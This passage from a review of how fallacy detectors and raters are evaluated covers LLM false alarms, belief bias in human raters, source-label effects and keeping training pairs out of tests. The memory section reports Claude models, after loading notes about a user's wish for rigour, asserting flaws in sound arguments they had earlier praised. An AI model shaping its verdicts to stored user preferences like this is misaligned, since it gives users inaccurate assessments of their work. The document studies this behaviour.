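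Singh presents the trained detector as more reliable than the Llama models because it needs no prompt, and users phrase their questions unpredictably. This matters less in a writing tutor or a moderation system, where the developer usually writes the prompt and the user supplies only the text. The prompt that Singh calls optimised is also only a few lines long. With it, the smaller Llama model caught more fallacies than the detector and raised about a third as many false alarms, though the detector takes less compute to run.

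(The paper's abstract gives the Llama models' F1 scores under the simple prompt as 63% to 72%. Those figures are accuracies. The F1 scores, which combine the share of fallacies caught with the share of flags that are correct, were 73% and 78%.)

### Reasoning models and over-analysis

False alarms were also the main error when Xu and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on their joke science questions and on the fallacies generated from logical rules. They mixed the fallacies with the 502 sound sentences from ordinary web text. Every model caught almost all the fallacies but also flagged many of the sound sentences.

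They conclude that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, over-analyse sentences and apply standards that are too strict. In their example, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on flagged the sentence "If you are a beginner, it is best to begin with a flat board" for applying a general rule too rigidly.

The F1 scores on the forum posts give this conclusion only partial support:

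| Model | Reasoning model? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 0.934 |
| Grok-2 | No | 0.921 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.891 |
| Claude 3.7 | No | 0.873 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | Yes | 0.863 |

The other four models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, scored between 0.845 and 0.857. Because the models missed few fallacies, the differences in score mostly reflect false alarms. If the test had equal numbers of sound and fallacious sentences, the scores imply that DeepSeek V3 flagged roughly 14% of the sound ones and the lowest-scoring model roughly 37%.

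DeepSeek's reasoning model did clearly worse than its ordinary one, but extended thinking made little difference to Claude 3.7, and o3-mini beat four of the six ordinary models. The reasoning models averaged about 0.87 and the others about 0.88. The results show that some reasoning models raise many false alarms, but not that reasoning generally causes them.

The instructions may have raised the false alarm rate for every model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models assumed a fallacy must be present, but the prompt in the extended version of their paper encouraged this assumption by describing the inputs as "sentences with logical errors".

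### False alarms caused by remembered preferences

A scorer's strictness can also depend on earlier conversations. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) studied language models that save notes about a user and load them in later sessions. In one experiment, a user described being hurt by feedback that left errors uncorrected, for example by failing an exam after too much reassurance. The model saved a note about this, and in a new session it commented on an argument the user claimed to have written.

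The researchers used 40 sound arguments, written on the same topics as arguments in a fallacy benchmark and at a similar length. A model's comment counted as a false alarm only if it asserted a flaw, not if it merely expressed doubt. Without notes, none of the five Claude models tested did this more than 4% of the time. With notes about the user's wish for rigour, the rates rose sharply:

| Model | False alarms with notes |
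|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged far more sound arguments when they had notes, while GPT-5.6 flagged only slightly more. In one case, Opus 4.7 flagged a business proposal for attacking a straw man, although it had praised the same passage when it had no note.

The low rates without notes don't prove that newer models no longer have the problem found in the Llama models. Liang and colleagues asked for brief comments instead of a yes or no, and their arguments were probably cleaner than Singh's Reddit posts. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 were also used to confirm that all 40 arguments were sound, so the test is partly circular for those two models.

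The increases are more convincing, because the researchers gave each model the same arguments with and without notes. But they didn't report whether these notes also helped the models catch real fallacies, so the notes may simply have made the models stricter. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect on some models. Sonnet 4.6 missed 26.2% of fallacies with such notes and 21.0% without them.

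If a scorer has a memory, notes that accumulate during a test could distort its scores, much as a model update would. Testers should empty the memory or load the same notes before each item.

### Keeping training pairs out of the test

Pairs used to train a scorer aren't a fair test of it, because the scorer may have memorised them. Testing on held-back pairs avoids this problem, but those pairs still reflect the same writers' habits as the training pairs. Suppose that "must" appears in 80% of the flawed versions and 10% of the sound ones. A scorer that learns to flag every argument containing "must" will be right 85% of the time on the held-back pairs. On a fresh set in which "must" is equally common in both versions, it will be right half the time.

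The test therefore needs pairs made by a different method. If a language model wrote the training pairs from a template, people could write the test pairs or make them by editing real arguments. Using a second language model is a weaker precaution, since the two models may use similar wording.

Singh's test meets part of this standard, because the 300 arguments came mostly from people and were never in the prompts that produced the pairs. According to the paper, the two sets share no vocabulary beyond common function words. But function words include "so" and "must", which a detector might learn as cues. The retrained detector correctly flagged a test argument in which the writer recovered after taking vitamins, "so they must have cured me". That wording is almost the same as in the sentence about the music and the plant.

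Developers need a third set to make choices such as which prompt to use or how many times to include the pairs, just as testers need separate items to choose a threshold.

Singh's 703 pairs are available online, so they may end up in the training data of newer language models. To keep a set useful as a test, its builder can publish the method and some examples, and keep the remaining pairs private.

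## How human raters respond to sound and flawed versions

Human ratings supply the labels for many contrast sets and the training data for many scorers, so any flaw that people overlook can affect both. In the Cardiff experiments, people gave arguments with weaker evidence lower ratings on average. But people may be worse at noticing a flaw when something else about the argument appeals to them. To test this, researchers vary soundness and the appealing feature independently, so that both sound and flawed arguments appear with and without the feature.

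### When the conclusion is believable

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) studied syllogisms, which use two premises to draw a conclusion about how categories are related. They varied whether each syllogism was valid and whether its conclusion was believable. The standard was deductive validity, not cogency.

In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates each read four passages of about 80 words, written like current affairs articles. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to say whether a given conclusion followed. The researchers told them to assume the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

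The table uses one of the four topics as an example. The percentages are the shares of students who accepted each type of argument across all four topics.

| Premises | "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" (believable) | "Some cigarettes are not addictive" (unbelievable) |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive, but some addictive things are | Valid: 92% accepted | Invalid: 8% accepted |
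| No addictive things are inexpensive, but some cigarettes are | Invalid: 92% accepted | Valid: 46% accepted |

The premises in the first row guarantee the believable conclusion, because the inexpensive addictive things can't be cigarettes. The premises in the second row don't guarantee it, because they could be true even if everything addictive were a cigarette.

When the conclusion was believable, students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. When validity and believability conflicted, they were right only 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

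As in Niven and Kao's mirrored items, neither the premises nor the conclusion gives away the answer by itself.

The students also explained their answers. Of the 22 who accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, only 6 mentioned both of the relevant premises, and 14 brought in irrelevant information. Such explanations can help a builder spot annotators who never compared the evidence with the conclusion, but they aren't a reliable record of how someone decided. Evans and colleagues interpret some of them as justifications for decisions the students had already made.

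### Less able to tell, or readier to agree?

Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that believing a conclusion makes people readier to say "valid" but doesn't affect their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. They were disputing the obvious interpretation, that people reason less well about conclusions they already believe.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) explains the argument, which relies on signal detection theory. The theory assumes that readers perceive each argument as having a certain strength. Perceived strength follows one bell curve for valid arguments and another, centred lower, for invalid ones. A reader answers "valid" when the perceived strength exceeds a threshold.

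The reader's ability is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations and written d′. If both curves are equally wide, then

d′ = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The threshold represents the reader's readiness to accept arguments, and it can move without changing d′. In this invented example, the same reader uses two thresholds:

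| Threshold | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 34 points | 1 |
| Lenient | 98% | 84% | 14 points | 1 |

When a reader applies a more lenient threshold, the difference in acceptance rates between valid and invalid arguments shrinks because acceptance can't exceed 100%, even though the reader distinguishes the two equally well. Earlier studies compared these differences in percentage points, so a lower threshold could look like poorer reasoning in their results.

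Dube and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer, which shows how acceptance rates would change if people's threshold for accepting an argument moved. The results for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell along the same curve, as expected if only the threshold differs between them.

The rates from the 1983 experiment don't fit this account well. They give a d′ of 1.3 for unbelievable conclusions and 0 for believable ones. But each rate comes from just 24 answers, and d′ is very imprecise when acceptance is close to 100%.

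Trippas and colleagues combined a much larger set of data, from 22 studies with 993 participants in total. Using a version of d′ that allows the two curves to differ in width, they estimated people's ability to distinguish the arguments at 0.67 for unbelievable conclusions (95% interval 0.52 to 0.83) and 0.62 for believable ones (0.46 to 0.78). On average, then, believability had little or no effect on this ability.

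But the average may hide differences between people. In one of the studies, 182 participants had also taken a three-question test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The 111 people who got at least one question right had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions but only 0.91 for believable ones. For the 71 who got none right, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55. The more reflective participants did better overall, but their ability dropped when the conclusion was believable. *The neural correlates of belief bias* cites a 2013 study that also found effects on accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability, when the syllogisms were complex and there was no time limit.

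Another objection, from Klauer and Kellen, is that a lower threshold isn't the only explanation for the results. A believable conclusion might make both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger, so more of each would pass the same threshold.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate these explanations by showing 40 students only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief changed how strong an argument seemed, each group would adjust its threshold to the arguments it saw, and both would accept similar shares. Instead, the group that saw believable conclusions accepted more arguments. A separate experiment, in which 38 students saw both kinds of conclusion, showed a similar pattern.

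Stephens and colleagues conclude that belief shifts the threshold. But this depends on their assumption that each group would adjust its threshold to its own arguments. All the students had first practised on syllogisms with abstract content. If they set their thresholds during practice, a change in how strong the arguments seemed could still explain the result.

Someone collecting ratings for a contrast set doesn't need to settle this dispute. On either account, believing the conclusion raises the ratings of both versions of an argument, so comparing two versions with the same conclusion removes much of this effect. A rating of a single argument still includes it. It's also best to avoid conclusions that nearly everyone accepts, because raters may score both versions so high that the flaw makes no visible difference.

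Some flaws are hard to find even when people can compare versions. In an online experiment, Trippas and colleagues showed people a valid and an invalid syllogism side by side, with content that was neither believable nor unbelievable. People were right 64% of the time when asked to pick the valid one and 60% of the time when asked to pick the invalid one. Everyday arguments may be easier to compare than abstract syllogisms, but these results are a reason not to treat untrained raters' accuracy as the upper limit for a scorer.

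### Irrelevant neuroscience and "strong" messages

Irrelevant details can also make a flawed text more appealing. In a 2008 experiment, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good and others were circular restatements of the finding. Each came with or without neuroscience that added nothing to its logic.

People without expertise, including students on a neuroscience course, found the explanations more satisfying with neuroscience added, especially when the explanations were circular. Experts did not share this preference. Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, so anyone adapting this design for a contrast set should include a control that adds an equally long irrelevant sentence on a different subject.

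Many persuasion experiments compare "strong" messages with "weak" ones, but these can't be assumed to be pairs of sound and flawed arguments, because researchers typically chose the messages by testing how favourably people responded to them. A message was strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompted mostly unfavourable ones. Areni and Lutz (1988) and O'Keefe and Jackson (1995) criticised this way of defining argument quality.

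The labels record which message people liked, not which was better supported. Suppose one message says a new exam will raise graduates' pay by 20%, and another says it will raise their pay by 1%. Readers will probably respond more favourably to the first, but if neither message gives any evidence, both claims are equally unsupported. A scorer that preferred the first message would be responding to the size of the promised benefit, so its preference would not show whether it can detect a flaw.

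### The same comments with different source labels

Raters' beliefs about an author can affect how they judge the same text. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested this in an online experiment. In January 2026, they recruited 510 people in the United States to rate news article comments from CoCoLoFa, the collection used to train Singh's fallacy detector, and kept the responses of 505.

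After reading a short introduction to fallacies, each person rated 32 comments, half of them fallacious, for logical accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. One group was told nothing about who wrote the comments, and the other four were told, respectively, that all the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, and an AI with human assistance. In fact, humans with AI assistance had written all of them.

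| Stated source | Non-fallacious comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Non-fallacious comments averaged 3.84 overall, and the label did not significantly affect their scores. But fallacious comments scored almost a point higher when labeled as human-written than when unlabeled, which reduced the score gap between fallacious and non-fallacious comments by more than two thirds.

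The label seems to have made people less sensitive to the flaws. If it had simply lowered their threshold, ratings of the non-fallacious comments should have risen too, since they averaged below 4 on a five-point scale and had room to rise. Participants in the two conditions that credited mainly a human finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 in the others, so they may have read less carefully.

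The results were similar among the 415 people who correctly remembered their label. It's still surprising that people who saw no label responded much like those told that an AI wrote the comments, since many readers would presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled news comment. Another study therefore needs to confirm the size of the effect.

Raters' confidence did not show how accurate they were. People who saw a human label gave the fallacious comments much higher ratings than those who saw an AI label, but were about as confident. Keeping only the answers that annotators feel sure about could therefore leave many of these mistakes in the data.

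#### How the models compared

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments, labels and rating scale to three language models released in 2025. The models rated each comment separately and repeated each rating three times. The table gives the models' average ratings for non-fallacious and fallacious comments, with the difference in brackets.

| Stated source | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
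|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 and 2.72 (0.80) | 3.67 and 2.33 (1.34) | 2.94 and 2.20 (0.74) |
| AI | 3.23 and 2.58 (0.65) | 3.46 and 2.29 (1.17) | 2.67 and 2.18 (0.49) |
| AI with human assistance | 3.27 and 2.62 (0.65) | 3.52 and 2.29 (1.23) | 2.75 and 2.16 (0.59) |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.38 and 2.66 (0.72) | 3.65 and 2.43 (1.22) | 2.88 and 2.20 (0.68) |
| Human | 3.50 and 2.83 (0.67) | 3.67 and 2.41 (1.26) | 3.00 and 2.22 (0.78) |
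| Average | 3.38 and 2.68 (0.70) | 3.59 and 2.35 (1.24) | 2.85 and 2.19 (0.66) |

The human label shrank the gap between people's ratings of sound and fallacious comments, but it did not noticeably shrink the models' gaps. All three models separated sound from fallacious comments better than people did when the comments had that label, but people had a larger gap than any of the models when there was no label. The paper's general finding that the models were stricter with fallacies than people depends mainly on the two conditions in which people were most lenient. People rated unlabelled fallacious comments lower than GPT-5.2 did.

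All three models rated non-fallacious comments 0.21 to 0.29 points lower when the comments were labeled as AI than when they had no label. None of these differences was significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons. Changing a source label is a control edit when the source has no bearing on the argument, so a drop like this would be a false alarm if a larger test confirmed it.

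Claude's averages all fell between 2.16 and 3.00, so its small gap could mean that it detected fewer flaws or that it gave few high ratings. Dividing each gap by the spread of that scorer's ratings would make the comparison fairer.

People rated hasty generalisations and false dilemmas relatively highly, while the models rated appeals to nature and tradition relatively highly. Combining their judgments might therefore catch more flaws than either would alone, although the study didn't test this.

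#### Why these comments aren't contrast pairs

Each article came with a fallacious comment and a non-fallacious one, but neither was an edited copy of the other. The two could differ in length, tone, point of view and conclusion, and any of these might explain part of the gap. These differences matter less when comparing labels, because people in every condition rated the same comments.

Some of the fallacy labels are also questionable. The study's definition of an appeal to authority covers arguments that rely on a genuine expert without giving further evidence. As Hahn points out, relevant expertise can be good evidence, so a high rating for such a comment isn't necessarily a mistake. Nahar and colleagues also note that expert annotators disagreed substantially about the labels in CoCoLoFa.

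### Scorers trained on crowd ratings

A model trained to predict human ratings will learn whatever best predicts them, including the raters' biases. Suppose a scorer trained on the four acceptance rates from the 1983 experiment used only the believability of the conclusion. Its best predictions would be acceptance rates of 92% for believable conclusions and 27% for unbelievable ones.

These predictions would account for about 85% of the variation between the four rates, a correlation of 0.92 with the human answers. A scorer that made them would be excellent by the usual standard of agreement with human raters, but it would give a valid and an invalid argument the same score whenever they had the same conclusion.

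Real ratings are more varied than these four numbers, but the same problem could arise in any dataset where raters respond more to whether they believe the conclusion than to the reasoning. Telling raters to set aside their own opinions, as the instructions for IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30k did, may not prevent it. The students in 1983 were given even stricter instructions and still accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

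Adding raters reduces random error but not a bias that the raters share. On a divisive topic, the biases of raters with opposing views may partly cancel out. When nearly all raters believe the conclusion, the average rating will be biased in its favour however many people take part.

To find out what a scorer trained on crowd ratings has learned, a tester can run it on pairs of sound and flawed arguments and ask a new group of crowd workers to rate the same pairs. If only the workers score the flawed version lower, the scorer has failed to learn something that the ratings could have conveyed, perhaps because its training data contained few arguments with that flaw. If neither scores it lower, the ratings used for training are a likely cause. If only the scorer does, it may have learned to recognise the flaw from other text, but the tester should first check that it wasn't responding to a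 surface cue.

Reward models provide some indirect evidence about human raters because they are trained on preferences, and many of them give style more weight than correctness on RM-Bench. We can't tell whether this comes from the people who supplied the preferences, because no raters judged the same answers in that comparison.

Developers can also change what they ask raters to do. Suppose that a rater's score for an argument is roughly

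score = a × soundness + b × believability

where a and b are the weights that the rater gives to each. For two versions with the same conclusion, believability is the same, so the second term cancels and the difference in score depends only on a. A scorer trained on such comparisons can't improve its predictions for them by learning which conclusions people believe.

In practice the cancellation won't be exact, because ratings near the top of a scale leave little room for a difference and some raters reason less well about conclusions they find believable. Hiding each argument's source would remove another influence on the ratings. Developers would also need pairs on many topics and enough raters per pair to detect small differences, since people often miss subtle flaws even when they see both versions.
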